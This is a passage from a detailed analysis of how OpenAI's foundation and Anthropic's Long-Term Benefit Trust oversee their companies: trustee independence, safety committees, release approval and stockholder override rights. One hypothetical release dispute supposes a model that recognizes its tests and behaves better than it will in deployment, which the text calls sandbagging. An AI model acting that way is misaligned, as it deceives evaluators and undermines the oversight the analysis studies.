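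Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Anthropic says the trustees are independent of its management and investors. Its ban on equity supports their financial independence, but doesn't remove the influence that comes from being invited in by the people they oversee or working alongside them. Bernanke, for example, will help choose Anthropic's directors and contribute to its economic research.

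The trust has often had fewer than five members. It had three from January 2026 until Bernanke joined in July, and three again between Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's arrival in October. If trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a majority of Anthropic's board while the company prepared its public offering. With four trustees, a vote could split two against two.

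### The loss of safety specialists

The founding trustees included Christiano, who had worked on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the four current trustees has built a career in AI safety, but the amended prospectus described the trust as having expertise in that field, as well as in national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express.

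The present membership has a reasonable defence. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, and they don't test models or decide on releases. People who have run a central bank or a large scientific project know how to judge senior candidates and resist pressure. Stubbs is also used to handling disputed evidence. He was on one of the teams that found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which most cosmologists had not expected, and he has recently written about keeping AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question.

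The criticism still has force, because trustees need to recognize when the company's account of a risk is wrong and when a director has been too ready to accept it. Trustees without technical knowledge can get it most conveniently from Anthropic's own staff. The three directors the trust had on Anthropic's board in October don't fill the gap, because none specializes in AI safety, whereas OpenAI's foundation has Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic's trust could correct much of the imbalance by giving its vacant seat to someone with a similar background.

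### A trustee who became an executive

The trustees hold no Anthropic equity, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The trust's single Class T share can't be sold, as HeadTopics reports, so they could not profit by selling their voting power either.

Cuéllar's departure exposed a limit to this protection, because he left to work for one of the leaders he had independently overseen. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he joined the trust in January 2026. In August, Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that he gave up his place on the trust to take the job.

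Keeping both positions would have been an obvious conflict, and nothing in the public record suggests that the prospect of a job changed how he acted as a trustee. He was also well qualified for the job. He had co-led a study that informed a California law on AI companies' safety reporting, which Anthropic endorsed, and the company wanted someone to manage its difficult relations with the Trump administration.

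The precedent is the larger concern. The ban on equity is meant to ensure that trustees gain nothing from pleasing the company, but a senior post at a company worth about a trillion dollars may be worth far more than a trustee's fee, and future trustees now know that such a post is possible. Many governments impose a cooling-off period on officials who leave for companies they used to regulate. A similar period of a year or two would probably be enough to keep most trustees from treating the role as a way to get hired by the company. It would also shrink the pool of candidates, since the people best able to judge an AI company are often the people an AI company might want to hire.

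The same problem is more visible at OpenAI, because its chief executive and most of the foundation's other directors also hold positions at the company. Anthropic at least requires its trustees to step down before they join management.

### Whether the overseer should own part of the company

At the recapitalization, the foundation received a $130 billion stake and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would take average growth of about 17% a year.

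The size of the foundation's stake today is less certain. Stokel-Walker still gave the original 26% in November 2026, but the foundation mentioned only "a significant equity stake" in its September announcement. Any shares OpenAI has sold to new investors since October 2025 would have reduced the foundation's percentage unless it also received more shares. The 26% figure is most reliable for the day of the recapitalization.

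OpenAI defends the stake mainly by arguing that it pays for the mission. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor writes that the recapitalization gave the foundation access to "significant resources". The foundation's projects include public data for health research, grants to community organizations and AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. It can fund more of this work as OpenAI grows.

Ownership can also make an overseer more careful about the consequences of its decisions. One with no financial stake might halt a useful product over a trivial risk, or weaken a cautious company until less cautious rivals overtook it. The foundation would also lose money if an accident destroyed OpenAI's reputation, so its financial interest and its safety mission sometimes favor the same decisions.

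How often the foundation's financial interest conflicts with safety depends on who bears the harm. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, and OpenAI's share price may hardly move. But the foundation directly bears the cost of caution. On the October 2025 figures, a delayed release that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. The warrant adds to the problem because it rewards very large gains but costs the foundation nothing extra when the price falls, so the foundation has a reason to favour risky growth over steady growth.

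Unlike ordinary investors, the directors can't keep any of this money, but its charitable purpose may make the temptation harder to resist. A director who would be ashamed to release a doubtful model for personal profit could sincerely reason that the same release would pay for medical research. The foundation's two jobs, giving money away and supervising the company that supplies it, can therefore conflict even when everyone involved is honest.

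Anthropic's trustees don't face this trade-off, because no grant programme loses its budget if the directors they elect delay a profitable model. They can't ignore profit entirely, since the trust's purpose includes stockholders' interests and long-standing investors can sue to enforce it. They have reputations and perhaps careers to protect, but no financial reason to prefer a higher share price.

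Anthropic also plans to fund charity without giving its overseers a stake. In October 2026 it said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn reports is separate from the trust. The fund will support philanthropic organizations and may also pay people whom AI has harmed directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs to automation. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic's outstanding stock would be worth about $55 billion, much less than the foundation's holding. But the trustees who elect Anthropic's directors don't have to worry about what happens to the fund's shares.

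OpenAI had less freedom to design its structure from scratch, because its nonprofit already owned an interest in the business and could not lawfully give it away to investors. It could still have split the nonprofit's work between two charities, with one holding the shares and making the grants, and another, with no financial stake in the company, holding the Class N stock and appointing the directors.

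## What directors must put first, and who can halt a model release

Replacing directors can be too slow to settle a dispute over one model, because an overseer may not have doubts about it until days before launch. At that point, the outcome depends on which reasons the directors may act on and whether anyone outside management can stop the release.

### The balancing duty and the mission-only rule

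Anthropic's directors have the same PBC duty in every decision. They must balance the interests of stockholders and affected people with the public benefit, whether they are approving a contract for computing power or a model that could help someone make a weapon.

This duty gives directors wide discretion, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company could delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times reports a broader warning in the September draft, which also covers long-term financial interests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the board could dismiss the chief executive while openly expecting a massive loss of shareholder value and still win in court, provided it had used a reasonable process to consider stockholders'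 interests.

The commenter is probably right, because Delaware courts review these decisions lightly, but a board that put revenue first would have the same protection. The balancing duty forbids directors to ignore any of the three interests entirely, but it doesn't specify how much each should count.

On commercial questions, OpenAI's company directors balance interests in the same way. On safety and security issues, the certificate requires them to consider only the mission. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware allows this because section 141(a) of its corporation law puts the board in charge of the company except where the certificate provides otherwise. Members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee are under the same restriction.

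Under this rule, an OpenAI director cannot vote for a risky release because revenue is short this quarter, a large investor expects it, or a delay would reduce the value of employees' shares. Anthropic's directors may consider those reasons, and they would breach their duty if they ignored stockholders entirely.

However, a director can restate many commercial arguments as arguments about the mission. For example, a director could argue that revenue pays for safety research, that a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who defend it, or that a delay keeps a useful tool from patients or scientists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, similarly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An OpenAI director could use that reasoning without mentioning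 money.

The mission-only rule therefore limits the reasons directors may give more than the decisions they may reach. It still helps anyone who later has to judge whether they acted properly, as long as there is a record. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) urged the attorneys general to require the committee to document important decisions as it made them, with evidence that it considered only the mission. Without such records, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a director was thinking about the share price or humanity.

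The memorandum applies this rule to the company's board and the committee's members but does not mention executives, who make the first decision on a release. The rule plainly binds Sam Altman when he votes as a director, but it is less clear whether it binds him when he approves a launch as chief executive. Since officers act under the board's authority, the directors would have good grounds for holding him to the same standard, but they would have to insist on it.

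### What counts as a safety issue

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the committee's members do in that role. The term clearly covers releasing a model that can break into computer networks, but not setting the monthly price of a ChatGPT subscription.

Many decisions fall between these. OpenAI's directors might have to decide how much computing power to give safety researchers, whether a business partner should get early access to a model, or how to design a chatbot that teenagers use for emotional support. A separate paragraph of the memorandum commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers but does not mention the mission-only rule. A plain reading of "safety" would include such risks, but a reading limited to catastrophes would not. Not For Private Gain also regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's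 commercial interests may conflict with the mission.

Directors have to classify a question before they know which rule applies, so the same directors could reach opposite answers from the same facts. They can take a competitor's launch into account if they treat a release date as a scheduling question, but if they treat it as a question of whether the company has had time to test the model, they can't consider the commercial damage from launching after the competitor.

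The Safety and Security Committee can bring a question under the mission-only rule by taking it up, because the committee's own actions count as safety matters. Its remit covers safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, so it could intervene over a rushed testing schedule but probably not over a lobbying campaign.

Anthropic avoids the boundary problem by having a single rule, but the law never requires its directors to disregard money. OpenAI's rule is stricter, which is worth some arguments over its scope. It can also be enforced from outside the company. Under Not For Private Gain's interpretation, the attorneys general could step in if the committee failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release.

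### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI manages severe risks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The latest published version appears to be version 2, from April 2025, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its internal practice.

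OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology, for example, if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. Before releasing a "High" model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", it needs safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified them.

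A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released, but only if it meets certain conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra the company's first Critical model because it could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether safeguards are strong enough.

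The decision passes through several hands:

1. Staff assess what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the reports. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, it estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Stokel-Walker reports that this decision belongs to the chief executive or someone he designates.
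4. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

It is uncertain how often the committee considers a model before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. It says the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and the committee "may" oversee them. The committee might therefore consider a particular model only if someone raises it.

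### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. The power therefore predates the recapitalization, but the California memorandum made it more explicit and harder to withdraw.

Under the memorandum, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even when the company's thresholds would allow the release. This power matters because the thresholds cover only severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to people in distress might never approach a threshold, but the committee could still halt its release.

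The committee belongs to the foundation, a stockholder in the company, so by default it lacks the authority over management that a committee of the company's own board could use. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must send California the contract and any material amendments, but doesn't have to publish them.

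If the committee does nothing, an approval right can hold up a launch that would go ahead under a power to halt. The memorandum uses both ideas and, for details, refers to "current practice" and to a resolution the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain complained that nonpublic documents of this kind may define the committee's powers, and asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. The word "may" in the November post fits a power to object better than a requirement of consent for every launch.

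The committee's chair has the right to attend the company's board meetings, see the board's regular papers, and receive anything else the board gets about the safety and security of AI. If managers never report a worrying test result to the board, this provision doesn't entitle the chair to see it.

The memorandum also obliges the company to give the foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this access to learn more before a launch by having the company's engineers run more tests, though the engineers would be testing their employer's product. Not For Private Gain argued that it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts.

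The committee acts as a group, so its chair cannot stop a release if he is outvoted. The memorandum bars him from the company's board but does not bar the other members. The foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice when it changes the membership.

Investors have less influence over the committee than over the company's board. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's certificate, reports that the company's stockholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The two states' documents do not specify this vote. Stockholders could use it to remove a committee member from the company's board, but not from the foundation's.

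### How Anthropic decides on a release

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Earlier versions listed required controls, but since the February 2026 rewrite the policy has called for a convincing argument about risk at future levels of capability. Anthropic makes this argument in Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which cover the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them.

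Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if, between reports, it launches a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

For the Risk Reports, Anthropic's experts draft an assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They promptly share the approved report and their decision with the board and the trust, which therefore normally learn of the decision after it has been made.

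The exception concerns what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This requirement is the closest the trust comes to a veto over a release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists it among the policy's special cases.

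Managers need the trust's consent if they admit that the risk is high and justify going ahead by pointing to their competitors, but not if they sincerely and wrongly believe that their model is safe, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the document that shows how much the comparison with competitors mattered, so they have considerable control over whether the veto applies. They could not easily hide an argument about competitors, because at least 200 employees see the full report and can report a breach of the policy anonymously. But the regular updates on those complaints go to the board, and the policy does not require Anthropic to send them to the trust.

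The policy ties the trust's approval to Risk Reports and does not mention it for the analyses that accompany launches between reports. Management could argue that a model launched between reports needs no approval from the trust until the next report.

Anthropic has also promised to delay development and release if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model but can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It has promised the same if all its leading competitors can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI calls this a very high bar. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, but the trust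 can't force it to pause.

### What the trust can do about a release

The trust's Class T stock entitles it to advance notice of certain key actions by the company, according to Morley and colleagues. Anthropic calls these terms "protective provisions". Notice gives the trustees time to object, and management has reason to listen because the trustees elect most of the board. But the trustees cannot use these provisions to block an action, and they would get notice of a model launch only if the certificate's list of actions covers launches.

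Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and leadership on how to maximize AI's benefits and reduce its risks. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in December 2023 that the trustees have no authority over staff (TheWrap, *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), so they cannot dismiss a Responsible Scaling Officer whose judgment they distrust.

Since version 3.2 of its scaling policy, issued in April 2026, Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on model training, tests and safeguards. The trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, and in a public review they can publish their disagreements with the report.

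This right could be valuable to trustees who are not AI specialists, but they had not used it for the August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted this and said that in their place he would at least ask for a review next time. The trust had only three members for most of the first half of the year, which may partly explain why the trustees did not use the right.

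Anthropic can also take these rights back more easily than OpenAI can weaken its committee. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. To protect their veto, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they had elected. If OpenAI's foundation stripped its committee of the power to halt releases, California could take the dispute to court in San Francisco.

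*Who controls powerful AI?*, The Standard's account of the October filing, gives no indication that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board can stop a release by itself. The committee could still be the body at Anthropic best placed to notice a problem, because Delaware law gives directors the right to inspect company records for purposes related to their role, and trustees have no such general right.

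Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on releases. Management still answers to the board, so the directors can decide whether to release a model whenever a majority of them wants to. But a director would have to raise the question before the release.

### One disputed release at both companies

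Suppose each company has finished testing a new model. The results are within its thresholds, the chief executive wants to launch in five days, and the overseers suspect that the model recognized the tests and behaved better than it will in ordinary use. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and treats it as a risk that still needs research. Comparing the results with the thresholds can't settle the dispute, because the overseers doubt the results.

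At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has recommended the release and Altman has approved it. The committee's chair learns of the test results if management has included them in the papers for the company's board. The committee can then meet and require more tests, or halt the release until it is satisfied. It doesn't need a vote of the company's board or the stockholders, or proof that the model crossed a threshold. This could all happen in a day or two. The members are not allowed to consider the revenue lost to the delay, but they may consider what users would lose.

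If the company released a model after the committee halted it, the company would break its contract with the foundation, which could also start replacing the company's directors. Management's better options would be to claim that the dispute concerns product quality and is outside the committee's authority, or to ask the foundation's board, on which Altman sits, to change the committee's members. The chair would lose most simply if his colleagues on the committee outvoted him, since he could then argue his case at the company's board meeting but not vote there.

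At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the launch. They believe that the model is safe in itself, not merely no worse than its rivals, so they don't need the trust's approval. The trustees know what they have learned from briefings. Their options look like this:

| What the trustees could do | What it requires | Time | Does the launch wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
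| Advise management or the board against it | Nothing | A day | Only if management agrees |
| Ask for an outside review | A Risk Report that covers the model, and reviewers they approve | Up to 30 days for comments once reviewers have the report | No |
| Refuse to approve the Risk Report | A case in which marginal risk plays a major role | A day | Yes, but not in this example |
| Persuade the directors they elected to stop it | Four votes on a full board | As soon as the board can meet | Yes |
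| Replace a director who refuses | A willing successor, and perhaps a committee's consent | Probably weeks | Only after a new board vote |

The trust can therefore reliably stop the launch only through the board. With all seven seats filled, the four Class T directors could block it by four votes to three if they all agreed, though the trustees can't instruct them to do so. The balancing duty would protect them from stockholders who objected to the cost. With one Class T seat empty, as in October 2026, a three-to-three tie would have let the launch proceed, because management doesn't need a board resolution to release a model.

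Anthropic could narrow the difference by letting the trust or the board's safety and risk committee suspend a launch while an outside reviewer examines it. The policy already sets a 30-day target for reviewers' reports, so management would know roughly how long a delay could last. Trustees could misuse this power, and a month is a long time in this industry, but they would have to justify the delay to the company and eventually to the public.

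OpenAI's committee has the stronger formal power to halt a release, but the best-known recent delay doesn't show how the committee would use that power against management. In its November post, OpenAI said it chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The power to halt a release matters most when the chief executive is determined to go ahead, and OpenAI's chief executive evidently wasn't determined to release Astra then.

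## Whether stockholders can overrule the foundation or the trust

The power to dismiss directors or hold back a model lasts only as long as the people it frustrates can't vote to remove it. OpenAI's investors can't vote to take away the foundation's special shares. Anthropic designed its trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule it, and since the company listed in November 2026, its founders have held most of the votes needed for that majority.

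### Anthropic's original failsafe

Anthropic gave stockholders the power to amend the trust because nobody had tested an arrangement like it. Morley and colleagues call the trust a "modest experiment" and the stockholders' power a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. If the trustees filled the board with incompetent directors, stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' agreement.

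The stockholder majority required to override the trust was meant to grow over time. The lawyers expected experience to show whether the trust worked, and they thought the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. By that reasoning, overriding the trust should be harder in 2026 than in 2023.

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued there that the trust might be powerless. He pointed out that outsiders could not judge the failsafe because the published descriptions did not say how large the supermajority was or who held the shares. He suspected that a few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach it. He added that the power could influence trustees even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who knew stockholders could abolish their role might avoid any decision likely to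 provoke them. If so, outsiders could not take the absence of an override as evidence that the trust was independent.

Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as evidence. He reasoned that publishing a percentage would have almost no downside for Anthropic, so the company was probably withholding the details because they were weak. This is the least convincing part of his argument, since companies keep agreements with investors private for many reasons. The point about deterrence is much stronger, but it depends on the threshold, because trustees have little reason to fear a vote that could never pass.

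He accepted that another group might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and he did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible. He suggested that Anthropic let an auditor read the unpublished trust agreement and report on it.

### What the 2024 certificate showed

Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the vote needed to change the provisions on the trust, which the certificate calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach it by winning separate votes in three groups or one larger vote of all the stock:

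| Who had to approve | Until a year after the trust's final phase-in | From then on |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 1: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Route 1: all other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 2: all stock with a general vote, counted together | 75% | 85% |

Stein-Perlman dated the final phase-in to November 2024, so the higher thresholds would have applied from November 2025. Neither the trust's Class T stock nor non-voting preferred stock counted toward those thresholds. This partly addressed his worry about Amazon and Google, because any non-voting shares they held would not have helped them overrule the trust.

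The three-group route was easier than the 75% figure suggests, because until November 2025 it needed only a bare majority in each group. Employees other than the founders had no say on this route through their common stock. The founders could block this route, but they could block the all-stock route under the later rule only if they held more than 15% of the general vote. Stein-Perlman at first considered the threshold "pretty low" and could not judge the later one without knowing who owned which shares.

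An amendment also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a five-member board. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have to support any change to its powers. Under the same rule, the seven-member board that Anthropic had by April 2026 would have needed six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors.

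Stein-Perlman thought this made Anthropic's description of the failsafe "odd and misleading", because the company had said that stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. The two statements can both be true, since the directors the trustees elect are not trustees and could vote for an amendment the trustees opposed. But the trustees could remove those directors if they learned of the plan in time, so the trust was well protected against changes to the certificate once the trustees had elected a majority of the board.

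Stockholders might still have been able to change the trust agreement without the 75% vote of the board. The agreement sets out who the trustees are and what they must do, so stockholders might have altered how trustees were chosen or had to vote without changing the certificate. Stein-Perlman suspected that the failsafe Anthropic had described was in that agreement. He also worried about the right of long-standing investors to enforce the trust. That right would ordinarily let them ask a court to hold the trustees to the agreement, but not let them change its terms.

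He could not reconcile one clause with the rest. On his reading, Anthropic could not take power from the holder of the Class T stock while the stock existed, and it would exist until the trust chose to convert it. That would have made the amendment threshold pointless, and he called this reading "crazy". He concluded that finding no serious flaw in the certificate was a "small positive update", and that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the agreement he couldn't see.

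### The founders' 50.1%

The listing ended the old system of group votes because Anthropic no longer has preferred stock. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Founder LLC was to receive its Class F share immediately before the offering was completed. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November.

The Class F share's portion of the general vote is fixed at 50.1%. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which is based on the final prospectus, Anthropic calculates the number of votes this requires on the date that determines who can vote. If the company issues more Class A stock, the Class F share gains votes to match, so raising capital doesn't dilute the founders' control.

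Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC regardless of personal holding, so Dario Amodei has no more say than any of the other six. Decisions normally take four votes, though some need more. Libnanews does not list those decisions, but a change to the trust may well be one of them.

If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A stockholders, subject to a quorum. If 60% of the Class A votes cast favoured a proposal, about 60% of the Class F votes would too. With seven founders, this could happen only if someone abstained, but it would become more likely if one left, because the other six could split evenly. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) expresses surprise that the company made the public its tie-breaker. The founders would still have some say in breaking the tie because they also hold Class A shares, which Libnanews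 notes they may vote as they please.

The arrangement has no expiry date, but it depends on enough founders remaining eligible. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September that at least three would have to keep a minimum number of shares. With three eligible founders left, two could direct a majority of the general vote. If the number falls below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. Founder control could therefore continue for almost 18 months after the number of eligible founders fell below three.

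The founders' charitable plans could affect how long their control lasts. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Each founder holds roughly 240 million Class A shares and would keep about 48 million after giving away 80%. If the minimum holding is above that level, keeping the pledge would shorten the founders' control. But donors can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

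### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

The founders can almost certainly stop the other stockholders from overriding the trust. Delaware law requires at least a majority of the voting stock to change the certificate, and all the other stockholders together have 49.9% of the votes. Any four of the seven founders can defeat an override unless the certificate excludes votes about the trust from the Class F share's voting power, which would be surprising. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers can't change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

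Whether the founders can use their votes against the trust is harder to establish. The blogger thezvi, in a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that they can overrule it "with the employees". The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic planned to authorize just before the offering closed. This stock goes to employees other than the co-founders, has no economic rights and votes only on limited matters. Thezvi adds that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that the class expires when the Class F share does.

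His conclusion fits what is known about the two classes. The founders already win any general vote that needs a simple majority, so they would need the employees only if changing the trust required something more. Libnanews confirms that Class T stock has different conditions for amendments than for ordinary votes. Neither its account nor thezvi's list of takeaways gives the threshold, and the cover of the prospectus refers readers to the sections on governance and capital stock. The old 85% rule may not have survived, since the share classes it was based on no longer exist.

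If Anthropic's seven founders vote together, they will control about 61% of the total vote after the offering. Of that, 50.1 points come from the Class F share and the rest from their Class A stock. Financial Express reports that each founder will have about 3.2% of the Class A stock, or 1.6% of total votes. Together the seven will have about 22% of the Class A vote despite owning only an eighth of the company, partly because Google and Amazon hold much of their investment as Class N stock, which has no general vote.

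| Total vote required | Share of the remaining 49.9% needed on top of Class F | Share of other Class A holders needed if all founders also vote their own stock |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 14% |
| 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 85% | 70% | 61% |

These figures treat the threshold as a percentage of all possible votes, including the Class F share but not the Class E votes. At two-thirds, the founders would need the support of only a few large institutions. At 85%, they would have to persuade most outside investors, and not voting would have the same effect as voting for the trust. The old certificate's 85% rule, which applied for only about a year before the listing, would probably have been hard for anyone to meet. With a built-in 50.1%, a popular management could realistically reach even 85%.

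Class E could change this in two ways. If its votes count towards the same total, employees could supply the votes the founders lack, and the two groups might never need public stockholders. If Class E has to approve the change separately, employees have a veto that the founders can't get around by winning over investors. Thezvi's phrase could mean either. The second would protect the trust better, particularly if the employees who had pledged the most to charity cared most about Anthropic's mission.

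Employees would not be neutral, however. They work for the founders, and the charities they chose receive more when the share price rises, so they face some of the same temptation as the directors of OpenAI's foundation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, staff with valuable equity campaigned for his return. Anthropic's employees could well take the other side in a dispute about safety, but there is no reason to count on it.

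The founders are also limited because the board usually has to propose a change to the certificate first. On a full board, they would need the support of at least one of the four directors elected by the trust, or three of them if the old 75% rule for the board is still in force.

Stockholders could bypass the board in two ways. The vote might change the trust agreement, where Stein-Perlman thought the original failsafe lay, instead of the certificate. Or, since Delaware lets a company make the rights of a class depend on later events, the certificate might already provide that Class T stock loses its powers if a specified vote succeeds. Thezvi's claim is fully true only if one of these applies. Otherwise, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees only with help from someone the trustees chose, and they could lose that help if the trustees acted first.

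### Who gained and who lost

The founders gained the most from the change. In 2024 they were one of three groups whose agreement could change the trust, and investors with enough stock could in principle have changed it without them. Now four founders can block any general vote, and all seven together can come much closer to winning a vote against the trust than they could with their own shares alone.

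Investors who bought preferred stock lost the most power. Holders of the Series A stock could once block the three-group route on their own, and so could buyers of later voting stock as a group. Their shares now count the same as any other Class A shares. In return, they can sell on a public market, which is probably worth more to most of them than a veto they had never used.

Employees gained a say they did not have in 2024, when common stock held by non-founders counted only towards the all-stock vote. Benjamin Mann may be one of them. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, as Protos notes, is often called a co-founder, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC, so he is presumably eligible for Class E stock instead.

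The trust is now safer from investors but more exposed to the executives it oversees. In September 2026, the founders were the only members of Anthropic's management who could have voted as a separate group against it. Now the largest block of votes belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, its president and five senior colleagues. Morley and colleagues wanted the trust to become harder to override as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Investors can no longer override it alone, but the founders may have fewer separate groups to convince than before.

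Comparisons that describe Anthropic before its listing may be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a Harvard Law School paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although it did not think Anthropic had resolved the tension between profit and mission. The important difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Since the listing, investors have also needed the founders' votes, so the advantage the paper identified now belongs mainly to management.

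Once the Class F share is gone, Class E disappears too. Ordinary Class A stockholders then decide general matters, while the trust keeps its right to elect directors as long as its own share remains. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Public investors might still be able to vote to end the trust, but widely scattered shareholders would struggle to reach a high threshold. If a fifth of the shares didn't vote, an 85% requirement would be impossible to meet even if everyone else agreed.

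### OpenAI's investors have no equivalent

OpenAI's other stockholders could not weaken the special rights of the foundation's Class N stock without the foundation's consent, even if they all voted to do so. The company's board would first have to propose the amendment, and the foundation appoints every member of that board. Stockholders would then vote, but because the change would harm the rights of Class N in particular, Delaware law would also require approval from a majority of that class, all of which the foundation holds.

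The agreement with California also keeps stockholders from overruling the foundation indirectly, because the company needs the foundation's approval before it gives anyone else the right to vote on directors. The foundation can agree to weaker rights, but that is up to its board and the state attorneys general, and investors can't impose it.

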